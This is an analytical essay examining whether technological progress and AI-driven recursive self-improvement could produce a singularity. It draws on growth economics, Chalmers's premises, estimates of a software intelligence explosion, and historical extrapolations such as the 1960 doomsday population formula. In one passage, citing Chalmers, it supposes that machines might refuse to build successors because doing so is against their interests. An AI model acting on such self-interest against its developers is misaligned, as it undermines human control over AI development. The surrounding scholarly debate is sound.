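Kurzweil can reply that industries speed up when they become digital, and that many have yet to do so. The economist John Quiggin doubts that the singularity is near, but his *Singularity draft review* (2005) gives an example of such a speed-up. He writes that productivity in communications grew by 4 or 5 per cent a year for decades, then by about 70 per cent a year from around 1990 for the kinds of communication that engineers could digitize. Music and photography also sped up when they became digital. In each case, though, customers wanted the information itself, which is just as useful on a different medium. Instructions for making a physical product, such as a meal, can't replace the product.

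### Why costs fall

Under Moore's law, cost falls with time. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed instead that cost falls with experience, by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If *x* is cumulative production, cost is proportional to *x*^(−*b*), where *b* measures how fast producers learn. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six such laws on past data for 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), and Wright's law gave the best forecasts.

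Wright's law beat Moore's law by only a small margin, and *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) explains why. In the past data, production grew roughly exponentially. If *x* grows as e^(*gt*), Wright's formula becomes e^(−*bgt*), the steady exponential fall that Moore's law predicts. The two laws make different predictions only when production stops growing at its old rate. If experience drives costs down, as Wright's law suggests, progress depends on how fast people can make more of something, and a smarter designer can contribute only part of that progress.

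Solar power shows the difference. In an essay for The Economist that Bownds (2024) reproduced on his blog, Kurzweil wrote that solar cells had become 99.7 per cent cheaper per watt since 1975, while capacity had grown about two-million-fold. That is 21 doublings, so the price fell by about 24 per cent with each one. The world had roughly two terawatts of panels when he wrote. After seven more doublings, which would take about sixteen years at the past pace, panels would supply nearly twice the energy people now use, even allowing for night and cloud. Unless people find enormous new uses for energy, production will stop doubling at that pace, and under Wright's law the price will fall more slowly too.

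Vaclav Smil, a Canadian scholar of energy and the history of technology, argues that nearly all growth, in both machines and trees, follows an S-curve, speeding up and then levelling off. He thinks Moore's law has misled people into expecting similar progress elsewhere. Kurzweil accepts the S-curves but, as *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) notes, expects a new technology to take over from each old one.

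New computing technologies have kept replacing old ones for a century, but in aviation a successor to the subsonic jet failed. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 until 2003, when the airlines retired it because it cost too much to run, and nothing as fast has replaced it. Whether a new S-curve takes over depends on physics and on what customers will pay for, so engineers have to judge each case separately.

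Even electronics improves less smoothly than Kurzweil's graphs suggest. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied catalogue records of about 1.74 million electronic components. Across 29 measures of performance, such as the speed of memory chips, they found that 78 per cent of the periods of substantial advance lasted a single year. Adding data on products and competing manufacturers did not improve their forecasts of the next jump. Computing power per dollar may follow a steady line overall, but an inventor cannot use that line to predict when a particular component will improve.

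### The slowest step

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine Wired, coined the word "thinkism" in 2008 for the belief that enough intelligence can solve physical problems by thought alone. He argued that a superhuman mind could read everything published about ageing and still not know how to stop it, because some of the necessary facts are not in the literature. Someone has to run experiments to find them, and the speed of those experiments is limited by how fast cells grow. Özkural (2014), in *Godseed*, makes the same point, although he expects AI to surpass humans. He thinks experiments and manufacturing "form a serious bottleneck", and that technology will reach a higher plateau instead of a singularity.

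A short calculation shows how much a bottleneck matters. Suppose that 90 per cent of a task becomes 1,000 times faster and 10 per cent does not change. The new duration, as a fraction of the old, is

0.9/1,000 + 0.1 = 0.1009

and 1/0.1009 is about 9.9, so the whole task becomes about ten times faster, not a thousand. A ten-year project with nine years of thinking and one year of experiments would take a year and three days. Infinitely fast thinking would save only the three days. Doubling the speed of the experiments, on the other hand, would cut the project to about six months. Computer scientists call this relation Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used it in the 1960s to show the limits of adding processors to a computer.

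In Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil says that the protein shapes predicted by AlphaFold, an AI program from DeepMind, will let scientists identify effective medicines a thousand times faster than before. He makes a similar claim in a talk reproduced on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*: "We found the COVID vaccine in two days." Moderna did settle on its vaccine's design about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorize the vaccine until that December. Manufacturing and trials, the last with 30,000 volunteers, took the other eleven months, even though the company overlapped stages that normally follow one another. Designing the vaccine faster could therefore have saved only about two days.

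The optimists' best answer is that good thinking also reduces the number of experiments needed. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI raised the success rate from one in ten to one in two, companies would need two attempts for each approved drug instead of ten, and the same hospitals and volunteers could test five times as many good drugs. Patients would benefit enormously, but a successful drug would still have to pass trials of the same length, so any one cure would not arrive much sooner.

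Kurzweil expects simulation to remove the need for clinical trials too. In the Economist essay, he describes AI simulating protein complexes, then cells, tissues and organs, and finally a whole body, on which doctors could test a drug for each patient. A writer at Econlib thought he made his case well but was "probably wrong on medicine". Kurzweil concedes that the larger simulations will require much more laboratory research. A simulated liver can reproduce only the processes that someone has measured or correctly inferred, and drugs often fail because of processes that nobody knew about. Doctors would also have to check the simulation against many real patients before trusting it.

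### Know-how that nobody can write down

Instructions also leave things out. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognize a friend's face without being able to say how, and no one learns to ride a bicycle from a book alone. Philosophers and sociologists call this tacit knowledge.

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British scientists who were trying to build a new type of gas laser that other groups had already made. He found no one who had succeeded from published papers alone. The scientists who succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had built one, and some people with such contact still failed. In 1995, after interviewing American weapons designers, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh argued that nuclear weapons design also relied on judgement that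 designers passed on in person. They argued that if a generation retired without training successors, later designers would have to reinvent part of the craft, even with the documents.

These cases count against the idea that a complete technology can be sent as a file. They are weaker evidence against AI, because a machine does not need written rules either. Neural networks learn to recognize faces from examples, and engineers now train robots on recordings of people folding clothes or handling tools, so tacit knowledge can become digital without anyone putting it into words. But this method requires someone who already has the skill. To make a device that nobody has built before, a robot would have to learn by trial and error, as Collins's scientists did when they built lasers that did not work.

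### Where medical nanobots stand

Kurzweil's nanobots, which he expects to map the brain from inside its capillaries, are the hardest test of whether matter will come under digital control. *Waiting for the Rapture*, the introduction to a 2008 special report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, called the singularity "the rapture of the geeks". In the same report, the physicist Richard Jones argued that the nanobots' designers had pictured ordinary machinery made very small.

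Machinery does not shrink so easily. Inside the body, water molecules constantly batter anything a few nanometres across, so a tiny gear would shake and bend. Surfaces at that scale also stick together, and proteins in the blood coat any foreign object within moments. Jones accepted that cells are full of working nanomachines, but these are soft and flexible, and they use the shaking and stickiness to move and assemble themselves. Engineers who want to copy them have to work more like biologists than watchmakers, and they cannot use many of the methods that made computer chips improve so fast.

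Today's devices are impressive, but they support his view. Doctors already use nanoparticles, including the fatty droplets that carried the genetic material in COVID vaccines, but these particles have no computer or motor and drift where the blood takes them. In November 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich described a magnetic capsule that can carry a drug to a blood clot. They steered it with magnets outside the body and tested it in pigs and sheep. It is up to about two millimetres wide, so it can travel through large blood vessels but not capillaries. A month later, teams at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan presented a swimming robot that has its own computer and can measure the surrounding temperature and change course. It is about 200 micrometres wide and 300 long, runs on light and works in a dish of liquid.

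A capillary is less than ten micrometres across, so that robot is at least twenty times too wide for one. It would also need a power source that works in the dark, a way to send data out through the skull, and a way to avoid the immune system. No one has yet put a nanobot of the kind Kurzweil describes into an animal's brain.

### Laboratories and factories that speed up

The bottleneck argument depends on the slow steps staying slow. The optimists reply that AI and robots will speed up physical work as well, and they now have some results to support this. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected a language model to an automated laboratory. The model designed mixtures for making proteins outside living cells, robots tested them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. After more than 36,000 mixtures, the system had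 cut the cost of producing the protein by about 40 per cent. People still prepared the chemicals and loaded the machines.

That experiment suited automation unusually well because each test was small, took only hours, and could run alongside thousands of others. Robots greatly speed up work of that kind, which includes a good deal of chemistry and biology. They help much less when a single test takes a long time, such as finding out what a drug does to a patient over ten years, because adding robots doesn't shorten the test.

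The drug Kurzweil used as an example in 2024 shows how long the later stages take. Insilico Medicine designed it with AI to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and took about 18 months to get from choosing a biological target to a candidate drug. In June 2025 the company and its collaborators published results from a trial of 71 patients. Over twelve weeks, lung capacity rose slightly in patients on the highest dose and fell in those on a placebo. This is encouraging evidence that AI can design useful medicines, but it came about four years after the design was ready, and a trial of that size cannot show that a drug is safe and effective enough for general use.

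Materials science has a similar gap between a design and a product. Kurzweil says that Google's GNoME program raised the number of known stable inorganic compounds from about 20,000 to 421,000 "overnight". The program predicted that the added compounds would be stable. When Google DeepMind announced the results in 2023, other laboratories had independently made 736 of them. Chemists can use these predictions to choose which compounds to try, but they still have to make each one and test whether it is useful.

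Factory robots are also becoming more flexible. In November 2025 the company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina over about eleven months. The trial shows that the robots can keep working in a factory, but they did one repetitive job on one line, which gives little evidence of whether they could run a factory. Changing how quickly the world makes things would take many more robots, which factories would first have to build.

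### What cheaper computing is worth

Quiggin asked in 2005 what would happen to the economy if computing kept getting cheaper at its present rate and nothing else did. His answer depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how much more people buy when a price falls. If the elasticity is 1, halving the price of computing doubles the amount people use, so they spend the same as before. In general, halving the price multiplies spending by 2^(*e* − 1), where *e* is the elasticity.

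Ten halvings make computing about a thousand times cheaper. If the elasticity *e* is 0.5, spending on computing falls to about a thirty-second of its old level. Computers become almost free, and the rest of the economy carries on much as before. If *e* is 1.5, spending rises 32 times. An industry that began at 5 per cent of the economy would outgrow the rest of the economy combined, and the whole economy would start to grow at the speed of Moore's law. Only an elasticity very close to 1 keeps computing's share steady, which Quiggin compares to balancing on a knife-edge. He judged that the real figure was a little above 1, because computing's share of investment had risen while industries driven mainly by computing remained small.

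Quiggin was sceptical partly because most of life had not sped up. His copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach him from the United States, about as long as a steamship would have taken in his great-grandfather's day. (A reader pointed out that publishing rights, not transport, had caused the delay.) The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, another contributor to the IEEE Spectrum report, made the same case using the life of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and lived into the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electricity, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and television, and he thought the inventions of his own lifetime had made far less difference.

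One person's impressions cannot settle this, but some figures support him. *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring* notes that about 100 in every 1,000 American babies died before their first birthday in 1900, about 20 in 1970, and a little under six today. The rate could not have fallen by another 80 after 1970, but most of the gain came from sanitation, antibiotics and hospital births, before computers were common.

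At Econlib (2005), the economist Arnold Kling proposed a test of the claim that innovation doubles in speed every decade. If it did, productivity growth should double too, and output per person in 2025 might be more than five times its 2005 level. American output per person grew by only roughly 30 per cent. Kurzweil had not made the fivefold forecast, and inventions can take decades to affect productivity. But computing power per dollar rose more than ten-thousandfold over the same period, so computing's direct effect on the rest of the economy was small.

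Optimists reply that computers have so far been unable to do most jobs. This is compatible with Quiggin's argument, since software that can replace workers in one industry after another would raise the elasticity well above 1. He reposted his review in October 2026 with the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". In a second repost, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), he applied the argument to the data centres that technology companies are now building. If superintelligent agents arrive, he wrote, AI will take over the economy. If AI transforms only some fields, such as coding and mathematics, people will still benefit greatly, but the companies will lose most of their investment. In late November he thought this second outcome looked "a bit more plausible" because, judging by figures he had seen, spending on AI seemed to be levelling off while its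 price continued to fall.

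## Could AI that improves AI bring about a singularity?

Quiggin's argument leaves room for superintelligent machines, which could arrive even if Kurzweil is wrong about technology in general. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion needs rapid progress in only one field, the design of intelligent machines. Once machines did that work, each improvement would help produce the next, while cars and medicines kept improving at their old pace.

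I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once people built an ultraintelligent machine, since a machine that outdid its designers could design something better than itself. His reasoning shows that the next machine could be better, but not how much better, how long the work would take, or whether later improvements would be as large.

### Chalmers's three premises

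Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into a formal argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argued that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, that AI more intelligent than any human will come soon after, and that superintelligence will come soon after that. By superintelligence he meant something at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allowed centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step. He also added the condition "absent defeaters" to every premise, meaning that nothing stops people or machines from using their abilities.

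Chalmers gives two main reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it, and a close enough emulation would behave as intelligently as the original. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should manage it faster. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100. Critics of the singularity can accept that human-level AI is coming. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years but argued against runaway growth in their intelligence.

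The next premise, that AI will soon surpass every human, depends on how people build AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because parents cannot adjust it to get a cleverer child each time. Brain emulation is not extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. Chalmers thought machine learning would be extendible, but Walsh objected that getting better at a task is different from getting better at learning. He pointed out that programs had learned to recognize speech, but people still had to improve the learning algorithm. That was true in 2016, but AI companies now use their models to write and test the code that trains later models, so the objection is much weaker.

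Chalmers argues that superintelligence follows if each AI can create a successor that surpasses it by as large a factor as it surpassed its own creator. His argument assumes what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. But if the gains shrink from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, no generation will ever be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the original designers.

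Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He answered that small differences in ability can have large effects. For example, Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) replies that this example comes from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that returns will hold up over many generations. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines.

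In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff argued that AI progress could accelerate even if the designers grew no cleverer. Suppose that two years of design work doubles the speed of computers, and that the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. With this hyperbolic growth, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would stop the process well short of infinity. Walsh, adapting a point from Vinge, objects that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess.

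Chalmers lists several "defeaters" that could stop the process. A war or an accident could destroy the means of progress, or energy and money could run out. People might not want to build such machines, or governments might forbid them. The machines might also refuse to build successors, because their designers made them reluctant or because they saw that doing so was against their interests. He thought a lack of will or deliberate prevention was more likely to stop the process than a disaster. But when he raised the subject at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not prevent such research, for fear that another country would get there first. The leading laboratories did pause or delay some of their training in 2026, though only for weeks.

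### The problem of the scale

All of this assumes that intelligence is a quantity. Chalmers and Walsh both point out that the choice of scale affects the argument. If intelligence doubles every year on one scale, it rises by the same number of points every year on a logarithmic version of that scale, and neither scale is obviously the right one.

Thorstad uses a similar point against the optimists. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a study by the computer scientist Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks. The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they look, because the Elo ratings that rank players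 in both games are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds.

Chalmers suggests replacing intelligence with any ability that helps create more of itself, such as programming. Economists have gone further by measuring the amount of computing a task requires.

### The growth equation

The model that economists use for this comes from Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to describe research in general:

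d*A*/d*t* = *R*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*

Here *A* is the stock of ideas. For AI software, *A* means efficiency, so if it doubles, the same computers can do twice as much. *R* is research effort. The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make discoveries only 41 per cent faster, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent *φ* (phi) measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, and negative if people have already made the easy discoveries.

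While humans do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies hire people and buy equipment. If *φ* is below 1, the growth rate of *A* settles at *λ*/(1 − *φ*) times the growth rate of *R*. Progress continues at a steady rate if research effort keeps growing and otherwise slows down.

Now suppose that AI can do all the research, and that a company runs copies of it on a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the chips can run twice as many copies, so research effort grows in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives

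d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(*λ* + *φ*)

The outcome depends on whether *λ* + *φ* is more or less than 1. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, as in Kurzweil's basic model of computing power and knowledge. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1 − *λ* − *φ*) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| *λ* + *φ* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First twenty doublings together |
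| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 1.15 years | 3.5 years | 101 years |
| 1.0 | 1 year | 1 year | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 years | 0.29 years | 7.2 years |

Twenty doublings make the software about a million times more efficient. With a sum of 1.2, all later doublings, however many, would fit into another six months, because the whole series takes just under eight times as long as the first doubling. With a sum of 0.8, each doubling would take longer than the last. A small difference in the exponents can therefore lead to a singularity or a slowdown, and economists have to estimate those exponents from noisy data.

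The formula eventually fails in any case, because fixed hardware can do only so much, however good the software. It also assumes that AI can do every part of the research. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the tasks that only humans can do hold back the rest. Better AI then helps by doing more research on each chip and by reducing the share of tasks that need a human.

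### Do ideas get harder to find?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, and the rest are harder. Between 1971 and 1991, for example, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. He argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make, whoever is looking for them.

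The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They measured research effort as spending on research divided by the wages of skilled workers, and research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by that effort. For computer chips, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so companies kept up Moore's law only by putting in 18 times as much effort.

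These numbers look like strong evidence against an explosion, but the growth equation gives a different result. An eighteen-fold rise in effort is a little over four doublings. In the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than 21 times, so each doubling of effort brought about five doublings of transistors. If *λ* is 1, *φ* is then about 0.8, and their sum is 1.8, well above the threshold. If chips had supplied all the research effort themselves, progress would have sped up even though each discovery was harder than the last. (In reality, chip research also needs factories and equipment, which chips cannot supply by thinking.)

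Returns to research look much lower in other fields. For the American economy as a whole, the same study implies that doubling research effort raises productivity by only about a third of a doubling. If the number of researchers grew only as fast as productivity, it would not keep up with the growing difficulty of their work. Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but this rules out an explosion only if the difficulty grows faster than the number of AI researchers.

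### Estimates for AI software

The most detailed case that AI software might pass this test is Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They ask what would happen if AI did all the research on AI software while the amount of hardware stayed the same. Better algorithms need no new factories, so the slow physical steps that hold back other technologies matter less.

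They explain the threshold with an example. One AI system writes a paper a month, and its efficiency doubles after two papers, so the same chips can then run two copies. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two copies finish in a month and a half instead of two months, and progress speeds up. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows. Growth accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

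Eth and Davidson express this as *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In the growth equation's terms, *r* is *λ*/(1 − *φ*), which exceeds 1 whenever *λ* + *φ* does. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated *r* for image recognition between 2012 and 2022, measuring effort by the number of people publishing in the field. Their central estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. They got 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best use of limited resources), 1.6 for programs that learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

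Most of these central estimates are above 1, but the range for image recognition extends below it, and the number of authors is a crude measure of research. Eth and Davidson raised their own estimate for AI software to between 1 and 4, to allow for new abilities and for improvements made after a model's main training. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power, which their scenario rules out. They put the chance of an explosion under these conditions at 30 to 60 per cent. A more detailed model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) draws heavily on the same Epoch AI estimates, so it adds little independent evidence about the threshold.

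Even if *r* is below 1, software could improve a great deal within a year. Suppose that the first doubling after AI takes over the research lasts a month. If *r* is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software becomes about thirty times better in a little under a year. If *r* is 3, they take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days, and the formula reaches infinity in under three months. Some acceleration could also start before full automation. Once AI could do 95 per cent of the tasks, human researchers could put twenty times as much effort into the rest.

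Training also causes delay, since a leading model takes months to train. Eth and Davidson answer that more efficient software could shorten each training run. If the first run took two months and each later one took nine tenths as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. But a company that uses efficiency gains to train faster has less left to improve the model.

### The need for experiments

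AI researchers need computers to run experiments as well as to think. According to Epoch AI, only about 10 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of its models, and most of the rest went into experiments. If a thousand times as many researchers had to share the same computers, most might spend their time waiting.

Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If *σ* is well above 1, a laboratory with many researchers can manage with few computers. If it is below 1, the scarce input caps output. For example, if *σ* is 0.5, and labour (*L*) and computing power for experiments (*E*) both start at 1 and are equally important at the start, research output is 2/(1/*L* + 1/*E*). If *E* stays at 1, output never quite doubles, however much *L* grows. At *σ* = 0, extra researchers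 add nothing.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated *σ* from data on four leading AI laboratories between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline model, researchers could easily replace computing power, and an explosion looked feasible. When they accounted for experiments on leading models needing more computing power as the models grow, their estimate of *σ* fell to about zero, which would stop an explosion unless computing power grew too. The same data led to opposite conclusions, depending on the assumed size of a useful experiment.

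Eth and Davidson argue that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and skilled AI researchers could choose better experiments and catch mistakes before running them. These are good reasons to expect some savings in computing power, but nobody has shown that the savings would keep pace with the number of AI researchers.

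Progress in algorithms may also depend on scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithms for the main stage of training had improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5 at small scale. If the best new ideas work only on larger computers, progress with fixed hardware should run out sooner. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues describe another explanation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Researchers may have looked for ideas that work at large scale because they knew larger computers were coming. With a fixed supply of computing power, they might have looked for different ones.

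A company could settle much of this by randomly giving some research teams more people and others more computing power, then comparing their results. Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues propose this experiment but admit that it would be expensive. As a cheaper substitute, they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computers, or both.

### AI research in late 2026

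AI already does a good deal of the work at the companies that build it, but none of them publishes a figure for its share of the research. Cunningham and colleagues collected the available measures up to July 2026:

- Engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Anthropic staff estimated that the model Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Technical workers in a survey by the evaluation group METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.
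- In a comparison of research decisions in April 2026, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time. Claude models released in 2025 had managed 50 per cent.
- OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

The trend is clear, but the size of the effect is uncertain. More code does not mean proportionately more discoveries, and people are poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, though they believed the tools had sped them up. AI systems are also far better at some parts of the research than others. They generally beat people at tuning a program to run faster, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complicated debugging.

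Cunningham and colleagues used these figures to check how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration. They measure a model's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Software efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year, so they took *r* to be 1. At that value, growth slows unless each tripling of efficiency at least triples research effort. A tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to the index, so each point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

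The best available figures fall short of that. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the earlier model was released in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If productivity rose fourfold between the two models, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point added about 9 per cent. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold rise. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high, which would widen the gap. But 9 per cent is an average, and they believe the gain per point has been rising. They conclude that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but could do so soon.

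An acceleration could also be narrow or short. Chalmers warned that an ability might improve itself without improving many others, and Cunningham and colleagues consider this likely at first. AI improves fastest at tasks that a computer can check, such as making code run faster or proving theorems, so it might speed up those fields while leaving messier work almost unchanged. Some kinds of improvement also have low limits. For example, if code already uses half of a chip's capacity, even a far more intelligent AI could at most double its efficiency.

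Forecasts differ widely. In a METR study of August 2025, experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) estimated the chance that the computing power effectively available for AI, counting better software as well as more chips, would triple its rate of growth by 2029. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028.

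In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He changed his forecast largely because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics. That progress is good evidence that AI can do difficult intellectual work, but weaker evidence about the pace of AI research, because testing an idea in AI can require an experiment on thousands of chips, while checking a proof does not.

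Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the Epoch AI estimates that Eth and Davidson rely on, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

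## Does the long record of growth point to a singularity?

Forecasters extended growth curves to predict a date of transformation long before anyone worked on AI. Their method is to choose a measure of human growth, fit a formula to its past values, and project it forward. This requires no theory of intelligence, so it offers separate evidence for the singularity. Two of the best-known dates it produced, 2025 and 13 November 2026, have passed.

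### Henry Adams's law of acceleration

In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams proposed a "law of acceleration". He estimated that the useful power people got from the world's coal had doubled about every ten years since 1840, and treated this as a measure of progress in general. In 1909 he extended the law to human thought. As *Making AI Inevitable* recounts, he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

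Adams got his dates from a rule in which each phase of history lasts the square root of the number of years in the phase before. If the mechanical age ran from 1600 to 2000, the electrical age would last 20 years and the next about four and a half, so thought would reach its limit in 2025. If the mechanical age had ended in 1900, the limit would come in 1921. The rule makes no sense, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. If the same 400 years are counted as 4,800 months, the electrical age lasts 69 months, which is less than six years instead of 20.

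The coal trend failed too. Twelve more doublings would have multiplied the power from coal by 4,096 between 1900 and 2020, but coal output rose only about tenfold. Better engines could not make up the difference, because the best engines of 1900 already turned more than a tenth of the coal's energy into work.

### Doomsday on Friday 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a more careful calculation in the journal Science. They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and found a formula that typically came within about 7 per cent of them:

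*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The exponent is almost 1, so the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. This is hyperbolic growth, and on that date the formula divides by zero. The date was partly a joke. They wrote that people would be squeezed to death rather than starve.

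| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For more than thirty years, world population ran ahead of the formula. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up, *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, noted that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the original paper and doomsday. A few years later, population fell behind the formula for good.

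Growth rates would have shown that the formula was failing earlier than population totals did. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it required growth of 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 1.9 per cent in 1975 and 2.7 per cent in 1990. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and was below the required rate by the late 1970s. Population stayed above the formula's figure for another two decades only because earlier growth had already put it above.

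The physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* blames the formula's failure on its lack of any limit on resources. Yet population growth slowed while the world produced more food per person, and birth rates fell first in rich countries. Births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures cited by the economist David Roodman (2020) in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. One leading explanation is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought governments might need heavy taxes to bring family size down to just over two children. The world average is now about 2.2, and although China and some other countries used coercion, most of the fall came from parents' own choices.

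The formula could not have held for much longer anyway. By 2002 it required the world's population to grow by 4 per cent a year, about the fastest rate that any country has sustained through births alone.

The three researchers gave their date a margin of error of five and a half years. They also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These margins measured only how closely the data followed the curve, and the researchers assumed that the curve would continue. The narrowing margins therefore don't show that the method was getting more accurate.

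### Why more people meant faster growth

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer explained why population might have followed such a curve. For most of history, extra food led to extra children, so income per person stayed near subsistence and population grew only as fast as technology allowed. Technology in turn depended on population. If everyone has the same small chance of a useful idea, and everyone can use the idea once someone has had it, then twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. Population's growth rate is therefore proportional to population itself:

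(1/*P*) d*P*/d*t* = *cP*, which gives *P* = 1/[*c*(*T* − *t*)]

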